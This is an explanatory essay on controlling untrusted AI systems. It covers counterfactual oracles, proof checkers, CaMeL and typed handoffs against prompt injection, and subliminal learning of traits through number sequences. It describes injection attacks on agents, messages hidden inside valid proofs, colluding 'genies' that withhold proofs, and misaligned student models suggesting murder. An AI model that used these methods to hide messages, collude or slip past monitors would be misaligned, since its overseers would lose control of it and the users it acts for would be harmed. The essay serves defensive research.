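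Hiding answers has drawbacks. The oracle learns only from the hidden episodes, so if one answer in 100 stays hidden, 1,000 training episodes take about 100,000 questions. If the question is whether a treatment works, doctors must still test the treatment when the answer stays hidden so that the program can score it. People also can't safely ask a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first oracle might expect this and forecast what will happen once they read the second oracle's reply.

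*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which people see every real answer. Answers are hidden only in the world model that the system uses for planning. But without episodes in which an answer is actually hidden, people can't check whether that model correctly predicts what happens when nobody reads a forecast.

### What the hidden-answer design assumes about goals

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) used diagrams of cause and effect to analyse the counterfactual oracle. It confirmed that the oracle has no incentive to influence the real world, because nothing that happens there affects its reward.

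That result holds for a system whose only goal is this reward. A model that learned some other goal in training, such as copying itself onto another computer, could write a manipulative answer even if that lost it the reward. Its readers would then be exposed to unlimited free text from a hostile author. The scoring program could also have a flaw, and if the oracle can word an answer to exploit it, the oracle can collect a high reward in the episodes that determine its reward.

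Restricting the model to a short list of answers relies less on assumptions about its goals than hiding some of the answers does. One answer from a list of 32 carries at most 5 bits, whatever the model's goals, although a reader who acts on a bad answer can still do a lot of harm. Designers could combine the two approaches by asking for a number from a short fixed range and hiding some of the answers. They would still need a separate argument about the effects a long series of answers could have.

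### How a machine checks a proof

Nobody can check a forecast until the event happens, and people may never discover that an answer was manipulative. Mathematical proofs are much easier to check if they are written in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq. Every step has to be an axiom, a definition or something that follows from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. A program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step is valid and the steps establish the statement in question.

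For example, a model can prove that the square of an even number is even by writing the number as 2*k*. Its square is 4*k*², which is 2 × 2*k*², and twice a whole number is even. If the model instead claims that the square is 2*k*², the checker rejects the proof, however persuasive the rest is.

The checker works the same way no matter who wrote the proof or why. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is also a small program that people can verify, as Anderson required of a reference monitor.

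*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, proposes putting an automatic filter between people and a hostile AI. In the discussion below it, one commenter argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes an unhackable checker impossible. Others replied that the theorem concerns statements that have no proof. A checker receives a finished proof and only has to read to the end of it, whereas a program that searches for proofs may search forever.

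The more serious doubt was about ordinary programming mistakes in the proof checker. One commenter said very good code has about one error per 10,000 lines. An honest mathematician might never encounter such an error, but a hostile model has a reason to look for one. Running each proof through two checkers written by different people would reduce this risk.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

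Until recently, formal proofs were impractical for most projects because they took experts years of work, even for a kernel as small as seL4. AI has changed this. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* applied the same approach to ordinary software. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running code on huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude also found bugs in the libraries that people had missed for years.

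According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that pass inputs to the libraries. They show that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Testing can't show this, because there are more than 10²⁴ possible inputs of just ten bytes, and a trillion tests would cover almost none of them.

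*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length of the proofs as 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives it as a billion. No person will ever read them all, but a trustworthy checker makes that unnecessary. This is a rare case in which an untrusted model can do an enormous amount of work without leaving its overseer a similar amount to review.

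The proofs describe the compiled code running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, but most laptops and servers use other kinds of processor. The proofs also cover only the ways the test programs call a library, so a program that calls it differently may still crash it.

### Whether the statement means what people intended

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people intended. This is a small problem for Fermat's Last Theorem because it fits on one line: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A mathematician can compare that line and the definitions it uses with the formal version in Lean.

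Software is harder. The cryptography company Succinct reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. For a complete cryptographic protocol, someone may have to read a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

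*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) distinguishes three ways AI-written proofs about code can fail. The checker may reject the proof, which makes the failure obvious. The checker may accept a proof whose statement has no connection to the requirements, though an automatic check can catch many of these statements. Or the statement may mention a requirement that the model has defined as "true", so that every program satisfies it. Such a statement can pass the automatic check.

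Even an honest statement can omit a requirement. A programmer who wants a list of names sorted might require only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name meets this requirement, because an empty list counts as sorted. The statement also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input.

An untrusted model therefore shouldn't make the final decision about what it has to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work becomes writing the statement and choosing the assumptions. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with this, but their example is fair. The head of Claude Code asked a model to formalise one of Anthropic's software kits and got 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but deny that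 such a run can establish that the remaining code is correct.

Proofs could solve part of the bug-fixing agent's problem. When the agent proposes deleting line 212, the repair tool could require a proof that the program behaves identically without that line. Such a proof may be possible if the line is dead code, but no valid proof exists if it is the password check, because deleting it would let strangers in. The tool could therefore block the deletion without anyone writing a rule about passwords in advance.

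This works because removing dead code should not change what the program does. Most other repairs are supposed to change it, so somebody has to specify the intended behaviour. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains why that is difficult. Logic bugs break the implicit rules for how software should work, and they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, an online shop that lets customers use a discount code twice may never crash.

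### Messages hidden in valid proofs

A valid proof can still carry a message, because a theorem usually has many proofs and the author chooses among them. For instance, the checker accepts the proof whether the author calls an intermediate theorem "step" or "lemma". If a model chose between two such names for each of the 29,500 intermediate theorems in the Fermat proof, it could hide 29,500 bits, enough for 57 encryption keys of 512 bits. A program could replace all the names with numbers, but the model could also hide bits in the order of the steps or the method of proof.

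Christiano's 2010 post imagines a genie that wants to destroy humanity but cares even more about avoiding its own destruction. If people ask it for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, it could give a valid proof that also contains a threat or a trick. So a filter withholds the proof and reports only whether it is valid. To stop the genie from signalling through its timing, the filter accepts proofs for ten minutes and always reports when the ten minutes are up.

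This verdict is often enough. The user of a software library wants to know that it won't crash and doesn't need the millions of lines of proof. Mathematicians do want the proof, because it may contain ideas that help with other problems.

Christiano thought people could recover a proof from verdicts alone, using a new genie for each question. Each genie goes free if its proof passes and faces destruction if not. People first ask for a proof one bit long, then two bits, and so on until a genie succeeds. If this happens at four bits, they next ask for a four-bit proof starting with 0. If the verdict is no, they know the first bit is 1 and ask for a proof starting with 10, continuing until they have all four bits. The result should be the shortest proof the genies can find, and the first in order among those of the same length, so no genie gets to choose it.

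That takes up to two questions per bit, but Christiano also described a faster method. People can add random conditions that each rule out about half of all proofs, until roughly one valid proof is left. Ten conditions would reduce 1,024 valid proofs to about one. For a proof a trillion bits long, it takes about 40 questions to find the length and another 40 to find the right number of conditions. The filter can then release the remaining proof in full, because the genie has no other proof that would pass.

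The scheme is weak because a genie can always fake a "no" by withholding a proof, even though it can't fake a "yes". Commenters pointed out that the genies might all withhold any proof that didn't contain the same harmful message. They wouldn't need to communicate, because each could work out what the others would do. Christiano first replied that no genie would accept destruction to help another, but later added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

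His failure matters most for attempts to rebuild a long answer from many short ones. A single verdict on a statement that people wrote themselves is much safer, because a model can't get a false "yes" past a working checker, although it can still withhold a "yes".

### Work that fits a checkable question

The best questions for an oracle have answers that are hard to find and easy to check. Besides proofs, such answers include a school timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once, or a faster version of a program with a proof that it gives the same results. A checker can compare the timetable with the rules in seconds. The model can still choose among valid timetables, so an overseer who worries about hidden messages has to limit who sees the timetable.

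Forecasts fit less well because they can only be scored later, and people may have acted on them by then. They work best for quantities that somebody will measure soon and that don't depend much on the forecast, such as tomorrow's rainfall. Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 in time to correct the oracle.

Much of what people want from AI doesn't fit this format. No checker can determine whether a company should enter a new market, or whether a letter to a grieving family has the right tone. An oracle also can't do work that requires trial and error unless a person carries out each step and reports the result. A programmer who had to run every test for a bug-fixing agent and type in the results would soon be tempted to give the agent shell access.

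## Typed messages between two models

Giving a bug-fixing agent a shell is dangerous partly because the model that runs the commands also reads bug reports from strangers. Several defences against prompt injection divide these jobs between two language models. A privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted material, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. How safe and useful this is depends on what the quarantined model may send back.

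### Sealed variables

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed sending back nothing that the privileged model can read. (LLM stands for large language model.) An ordinary program called the controller sits between the two models and stores the quarantined model's answers under names. If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the assistant works like this:

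1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and tells the privileged model only the name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the text to the user.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the user's messages, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for deleting anything. The privileged model never receives the instruction. The summary can still mislead the user, as an oracle's answer can. For example, it could persuade the user to paste a block of coded text that secretly contains their private data into a stranger's website.

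Willison called his design "pretty bad" because it would make assistants harder to build and worse to use. He later learned of another flaw. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the notes of their last meeting. The quarantined model has to find the address, and anyone who can edit the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model then sends the document to `$VAR3` without checking whose address that is.

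### One request in CaMeL

In 2025, Debenedetti and others published CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that fixes this flaw. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* using the example of a user who wants the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

The privileged model starts by writing the whole plan as a program, before either model has read the email. In simplified form, it looks like this:

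```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to=address, body="See you at tomorrow's meeting")
```

A special interpreter then runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The email came from outside, so it gets the label "untrusted". The address inherits that label because the quarantined model took it from the email. The reminder's text is trusted because the privileged model wrote it after reading only the user's request.

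Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy. In this example, the policy always lets the program fetch the last email but lets it send only to a recipient the user trusts. If the address is unknown, CaMeL can ask the user to approve the message. An attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but the program won't send anything there without the user's consent. The attacker also can't add a step, because the program was complete before the quarantined model read the email.

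Somebody has to write and update these policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start approving everything.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that CaMeL's labels can also miss information when a program skips a step. Suppose a program sets a flag to "rich", changes it to "not rich" if the user's bank balance is low, and emails a stranger if the flag is still "rich". When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the flag never picks up the balance's "secret" label and the email goes out. CaMeL can also leak one bit each time it retries a failed program, because the part that decides to retry does not track labels.

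These gaps matter only if someone writes a program that exploits them. A privileged model that aims only to help its user has little reason to write one, but a model with its own aims might. The gaps therefore matter more to an overseer who distrusts both models than to one who worries only about malicious emails.

### What CaMeL costs

With its policies on, CaMeL completes fewer than half as many AgentDojo tasks as an undefended agent. Hempel and colleagues found that it completed 40.4% of ordinary tasks and that 0.4% of attacks succeeded. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 66.7% with the policies off and 37.5% with them on. Sixteen tasks is a small sample, but a second model, MiMo-v2.5, showed a similar drop, from 70.8% to 37.5%. Some of these tasks require the agent to pay a bill using details from an untrusted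 file, and a strict policy has to refuse that payment.

Planning in advance can also reduce task success by itself. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without any policies on AssetOpsBench, in which one agent hands out parts of a job to four specialist agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so better planners may lose less.

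Estimates of CaMeL's extra computing vary widely. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it needed 2.8 times as many input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and 2.7 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. With Gemini 2.5 Flash under attack, *AttriGuard* (2026) measured about 127,000 input tokens per task, compared with about 12,000 for an undefended agent. *ToolFence* (2026) measured an average of 81.7 seconds per task instead of 6.3 with Qwen3-max, and attributed the delay to repeated model calls to write code for the restricted interpreter.

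Small models have the same problem. In tests on 15 models, *CapLite* (2026) found that only 20 of 13,935 attacks got past CaMeL, but that CaMeL cost 5.5 times as much as CapLite for the same utility. AttriGuard, ToolFence and CapLite are defences that compete with CaMeL, so their developers had a reason to emphasise its drawbacks. Even so, a delay of a minute or two is short compared with waiting for a person to review each action.

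### Planning without feedback

Unlike an ordinary agent, CaMeL's privileged model has to write code that handles a result it will never see. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a description of the output format to every tool. For a fixed set of tools, this only has to be done once, but the descriptions don't help when the next step depends on what the output says. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever an email requests, the privileged model can't list the steps in advance.

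The privileged model can, however, write a plan so general that it loses the protection of a fixed plan. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In Garby and colleagues' tests, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a loop that could call whichever tool the file named, so whoever wrote the file could choose the actions even though the plan never changed. Two attacks succeeded this way with CaMeL's policies turned off.

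#### Agents that use a screen

Feedback matters even more for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because a click at the same position might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to these agents.

The privileged model writes a program with a branch for each situation it expects. When the program runs, a quarantined model looks at the screen and describes it. A separate model call checks whether the description matches a prediction in the program, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and returns yes or no. The interpreter uses the answer to choose a branch. This lets the program react to the screen even though the privileged model never sees the screen.

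The programs are long because the privileged model has to prepare for many possible situations. They average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's AgentDojo plans. About half the steps in a plan never run.

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks such as editing a document. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, the protected agent completed 31 (28%) with its first plan and 62 (57%) with at least one of five plans. The paper's main claim is that the design retains up to 57% of the original performance. Reaching 57% in practice would require someone to pick a working plan out of the five, so 28% is a better guide to what a user would get from a single attempt.

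The choice of privileged model made a large difference. GPT-5 completed 12 of the 17 tasks, and Grok-4, the next best of the nine models, completed 10. Changing the model that looked at the screen hardly affected the results. Newer models would probably do better, since all of these date from 2025.

The defence used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Foerster and colleagues also tried Fides, a related design that consults the privileged model after every step but hides what the tools returned. It achieved similar results with 29.6 times as many tokens.

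The complete plan exists before the first action, so a human overseer can inspect it and refuse to run it. But reading 213 lines with 40 branches for every task would be hard work.

A more promising way to give the privileged model feedback is to let it test its program in a simulation first. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, that does this with invented data. The agent can read every result and error message from the simulation because no attacker has touched them. Only the finished program runs on real data. However, somebody has to build the simulation, and the real data may still differ from it in unexpected ways.

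### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass work to each other, even if each agent uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a Slack message to Julie summarizing all job applicants, but the database contained an attacker's instruction to email the data to an outside address.

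The coordinating agent's program put the summary inside a sentence telling the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treated the whole sentence as a request from its user, so its privileged model read the attacker's instruction as trusted text. That model then wrote a program that sent the message to Julie and emailed it to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving messages between agents one field for instructions and another for data. Their interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model never sees the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% when each agent used ordinary CaMeL, and none with the separate fields. On AssetOpsBench, the change lowered utility by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

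### Sending back only numbers and choices

Sealed variables don't help when the privileged model's task depends on what the untrusted material contains. For example, a model that receives no information from a bug report can only guess what is wrong with the program.

Willison's original design let the quarantined model sort text into fixed categories, as a single exception, as long as ordinary code checked that its answer was one of them. Willison later described a similar pattern in which separate models each read one file and return only whether it is relevant. NCC Group, whose staff test AI systems for weaknesses, recommends converting text into a safe type before it reaches a trusted model, and insists that fixed code, not another model, check the type. For example, if a model reads a product description and returns only a suggested quantity, an attacker can at most change the quantity.

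Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, turned this idea into a general method. The quarantined model may send the privileged model a message, called a handoff, that contains only these types:

- whole numbers
- decimal numbers
- yes or no
- items from a fixed list that the designer has checked in advance.

A handoff can combine several of these and can include sealed variables that the privileged model can't read. Messages to the quarantined model can contain anything, since that model can't take actions.

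Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists because a long list of numbers could spell out an instruction, with one number for each letter. A single whole number needs a limit too, because a number with enough digits can encode any text. Their general definition allows any whole number, although fields such as line numbers have a natural maximum. The types are meant to keep out instructions. Models can also pick up traits when developers train them on another model's numbers, but that is a separate problem.

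#### Fixing a bug without reading the report

In the bug-fixing version, four models share the work:

1. A quarantined agent reads the bug report and explores a copy of the code. Its handoff gives one of 52 bug categories, one of three sizes of fix and a short list of suspicious places in the code. For each place it gives a file number, the first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "may contain the bug" or "test that covers it".
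2. A planner, which has not seen the report, reads the handoff and explores a clean copy of the code. It writes three possible plans in ordinary English.
3. A judge reads the report and compares the plans in pairs. It returns only the number of the best one.
4. The privileged agent receives the handoff and the chosen plan. It works on another clean copy of the code with full use of a shell, and produces the repair.

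The plans can be free text because the planner never read anything the attacker wrote. The judge read the report, so an attacker may control its choice, but the judge can choose only between plans that the planner wrote.

In a project with 4,096 files of up to 1,024 lines each, every suspicious place can carry about 34 bits: 12 for the file number, 3 for the role and 19 for the two line numbers. The bug category and size of fix add about 7 bits per handoff, so a handoff with five places can carry about 177 bits. That is far more than the 26 bits of the three-field repair message, but much less than a short comment can carry.

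The guarantee also depends on the code containing no hidden instructions. If an attacker has hidden one in a code file, as in the attack on Claude Code, a bug report could produce a handoff that points the privileged agent to it.

### Three tests of the method

Jacob and colleagues built a defended and an undefended version of three agents. The utility figures come from runs without an attack.

| Agent | Model | Utility, undefended | Utility, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
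|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent had to find and buy the right product for each of 500 instructions in a simulated shop. The quarantined model gave every review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. The privileged model saw the median scores and the number of reviews. The attacker added text to one review, claiming that the product was a banned substance and telling the agent to leave the page.

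The calendar agent arranged meetings by email for 100 pairs of simulated people. The quarantined model turned the other person's emails into a list of one-hour slots, and put details such as the location in a sealed variable. The attacker asked for the user's whole calendar, and the attack succeeded if any reply contained a marker planted in the descriptions of private events. The defence stopped every attack. But the other person could still suggest one slot at a time and work out from the replies when the user was busy. The test did not count this as a leak.

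The small gains in utility for these two agents amount to three shopping instructions and one meeting, so the safest reading is that the defence did not reduce utility. These tasks suit a narrow interface because a score or a time slot contains most of the information the privileged model needs.

On 180 real problems from SWE-bench Lite, the undefended bug-fixing agent fixed 123 and the defended one fixed 81, about a third fewer. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to how much a fix depends on the written description of the bug. A user might explain that a date should appear with the year first, but the handoff can include only that the display code on lines 40 to 52 has a formatting problem. The privileged agent then has to guess which format the user wanted.

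In this test, the attacker told the agent to create an extra file with a meaningless name. GPT-5.2 nearly always did so when undefended, perhaps because the request looked harmless. The defended agents scored perfectly because the design kept the attacker's words from reaching the model that acted, and it would have kept out a more cleverly worded instruction too.

Jacob and colleagues set aside 52 other problems for developing the handoff and tested many versions before choosing one. A company would have to repeat some of this work for every new kind of task.

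### False values in valid fields

A value can have the right type and still be false. Suppose an attacker files a bug report falsely claiming that the login page rejects valid users. The handoff might give the category "incorrect conditional logic" and the lines containing the password check. Every field is valid and none contains an instruction, but the planner may suggest weakening the check. The judge, which has read the attacker's report, may then choose that plan. Only the privileged agent's judgement, or a later review, would stop the change.

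Jacob and colleagues reply that this is outside the scope of their defence. They define prompt injection as input that makes a model depart from its task, and an agent that acts on a false bug report is still trying to fix a bug. They acknowledge that an attacker could mislead the privileged agent through the handoff and cause harm. The distinction fairly describes what the method guarantees, but a false bug report could still lead the agent to remove a password check.

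Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, argue that a secure agent also has to protect its judgement. They write the requirement as

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where *q* is the user's request, *d* is the untrusted material and J is the agent's decision. The symbol δ stands for anything an attacker adds that should make no difference to the right answer. If a scientific paper includes a sentence saying that leading experts admire it, an agent reviewing the paper should give it the same score as it would without that sentence.

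CaMeL doesn't meet this requirement, because a model can write a biased review without taking any forbidden action. Qu and colleagues think the requirement is much harder to meet than the rules CaMeL enforces. A designer can keep an email away from the model that chooses the actions, but a reviewer has to read the paper. The requirement also doesn't cover an important kind of deception. A made-up complaint that a tent leaks is relevant to anyone buying a tent, so an agent could ignore every irrelevant sentence and still believe the lie.

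Designers can make some lies less effective, as the shopping agent's use of a median shows. If five reviews give support scores of 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, the median is 8, and replacing one of the 9s with a 0 leaves it at 8. An attacker would need to control three of the five reviews to lower the median to 0. A bug report usually has only one author, so the bug-fixing agent can't protect itself by taking a median.

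#### Choosing from a small set

Another approach is to accept that an attacker may choose the value, but limit the options. In Garby and colleagues' programming language, a program must use the `endorse` command to treat an untrusted value as trusted. In their example, an agent sorts an email into one of a few categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply. With eight categories, the attacker can influence the subject by at most 3 bits and cannot add text.

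The explicit command helps a reviewer find every place where a program makes such an exception. Garby and colleagues also proved that endorsing a value can't make secret data public. The value becomes trusted but keeps any "secret" label.

The Randori agent, which can endorse values in its plans, completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice what CaMeL scored with policies on. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the payment details. Removing `endorse` stopped this attack but also blocked honest payments of this kind, and it lowered Qwen3.7-plus's score on ordinary tasks from 75% to 62.5%.

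In the successful attacks, the agent endorsed payment details that could name any account, not just one from a small set. A bank could limit the choice to accounts the user has paid before. With 30 such accounts, the attacker would have less than 5 bits of influence over who gets paid and couldn't add an account of their own. The user would have to approve each new payee separately, and the attacker could still change the amount unless the bank limited that too.

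Small sets of allowed answers work badly for agents that use a screen, because a yes or no can decide what the agent clicks. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The quarantined model reported a cookie banner, the program ran its steps for closing one, and the click opened the advertiser's website. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code stopped some versions of the attack, but a second model couldn't reliably tell fake banners from real ones without also rejecting harmless pages.

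### Trusting the model that acts

Splitting the work between two models protects the privileged model from what strangers write, but it does not prevent harm by the privileged model itself. In the bug-fixing design, that model has a shell and can write any code, so the narrow interface does not restrain it if it has aims of its own.

Rules on the actions themselves can help with this. Garby and colleagues' tools check the labels on what they receive, so a plan that never uses `endorse` can't get past those checks even if an attacker fully controls the privileged model. TACIT's compiler protects secrets in a similar way. But a privileged model that can use `endorse` freely can endorse its own data to get it past the checks, so an overseer who distrusts the model would have to decide which values it may endorse.

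## Number sequences that carried a hidden trait

Restricting a message to numbers keeps out an attacker's instructions, but the numbers can still pass on the traits of the model that wrote them if developers use them to train another model. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a model trained only on another model's number sequences can pick up that model's traits, such as a liking for owls. This result matters for narrow interfaces because every sequence had passed a strict format check.

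### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues used two copies of the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, as a teacher and a student:

1. They instructed the teacher to love owls.
2. They repeatedly showed the teacher a few numbers and asked it to continue the list.
3. A program discarded every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They trained the student, which never saw the instruction about owls, to give the same replies as the teacher.
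5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

The student chose owls more than 60% of the time, according to *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, a Live Science news report on the study. Students trained on a neutral model's numbers chose owls 12% of the time, so training on number lists alone can't explain the change.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reran the original code on smaller, publicly available models. They had each teacher model write 30,000 replies of up to ten numbers between 0 and 999, then used 10,000 of the replies that passed the filter for training.

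Cloud and colleagues also used misaligned teachers, which give harmful or hostile answers. In such experiments, researchers remove numbers with unpleasant associations. *Subliminal Corruption* (Vir and Bhatnagar, 2025) followed the original approach and banned 666, 911, 187, 13, 420 and 69. Students still became misaligned. Live Science reports that when a user complained about their husband, one student recommended murdering him in his sleep. Another proposed ending suffering by "eliminating humanity".

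Vir and Bhatnagar trained a teacher model, GPT-2 (a small model from 2019), to agree with users' false statements. A student model trained on only 250 of the teacher's number sequences also agreed with false statements about 94% of the time. That figure may be unreliable because a simple program judged the answers by comparing sentences for similarity.

### Why copying numbers moves a student towards its teacher

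Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start out identical. A toy model with two internal settings, *x* and *y*, shows the idea. Both start at 0. The model answers *x* + *y* when asked for a number, and *x* is how much it likes owls.

A developer creates an owl-loving teacher by raising *x* to 1, so the teacher answers 1. The student starts with both settings at 0 and is trained to answer 1 as well. Training changes each setting in proportion to its effect on the answer. The two settings have the same effect, so both rise to 0.5. The student's liking for owls is now 0.5, although nobody mentioned owls during its training.

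The general argument works the same way. Let Δ be the small change that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let J be a table of how strongly each setting affects each output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's settings in the direction JᵀJΔ. Multiplying this direction by Δ, entry by entry, and adding up the results shows how far the step goes the teacher's way:

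Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

A square is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher. It moves the student at least partly in the teacher's direction unless the outputs show no difference between the two models. The argument holds regardless of what the outputs mean.

The theorem covers only a small step from the shared starting point. Real training takes many steps, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), which extends the idea to quantum models, points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee the direction of the later ones.

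In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens over a full training run. Their teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that had no meaning. The student learned only to copy the spare outputs, and only on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, it recognised an average of 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each training step that pointed towards digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student copied the spare outputs just as well.

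A student that sees only the teacher's chosen numbers learns more slowly than one that sees the probabilities behind them. Similarly, one short message can state that a coin lands heads 52% of the time, but an observer needs about 2,500 flips to tell that coin from a fair one with reasonable confidence. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a simplified version of the experiment. A student given the full probabilities recovered the teacher's trait almost exactly from a few hundred sequences, while one given only the chosen numbers fell well short even after tens of thousands. A log that stores a model's probabilities is therefore riskier to reuse than one that stores only its final choices.

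### When the teacher and student are different models

Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different base models. The toy example suggests a reason, since a different student whose liking for owls was −*x* would come to dislike owls if it copied the teacher's number. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student mainly learns one direction in the model's internal activity, and that this direction closely matches the one the teacher's instruction produces. Different models represent the same concept differently, so a direction that means "owls" in one may mean little in another.

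Transfer is much stronger when the teacher and student start from the same model, but later work showed that it can happen even when they don't. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on number sequences from Pythia and OLMo, two families of small research models. They counted how many students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

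| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same start, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different start and different order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effects between different models were usually small, and the strongest ones in Pythia often came after training long enough to harm the student's general language ability. But when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Choosing another base model is therefore a poor precaution for a developer who trains on probabilities, though it is useful when training only on numbers.

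### How reliable the effect is

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the basic result, but the effect varied widely. One student model gave Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for its control. Several animals became less popular after training that should have promoted them, and Ministral 8B hardly changed.

Researchers disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. Developers often use LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of changing all of a model's weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. However, Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a small Pythia model by training all its weights, and Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment didn't use LoRA.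 The effect is therefore not purely a LoRA artifact, though training all the weights seems to weaken it in chat models.

Nief and colleagues also found that the trait may appear only under conditions similar to those used in training. One student had trained with a standard opening instruction identifying it as Qwen. It named wolves in 50.4% of answers with that instruction and 12.9% without it, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. A tester who left out the instruction would have concluded that the training was harmless.

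### Why a stricter format doesn't help

An overseer might struggle to spot the trait in the numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical test to tell a panda-loving teacher's sequences from a neutral model's. Given one of each, it would correctly identify the teacher's sequence about 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

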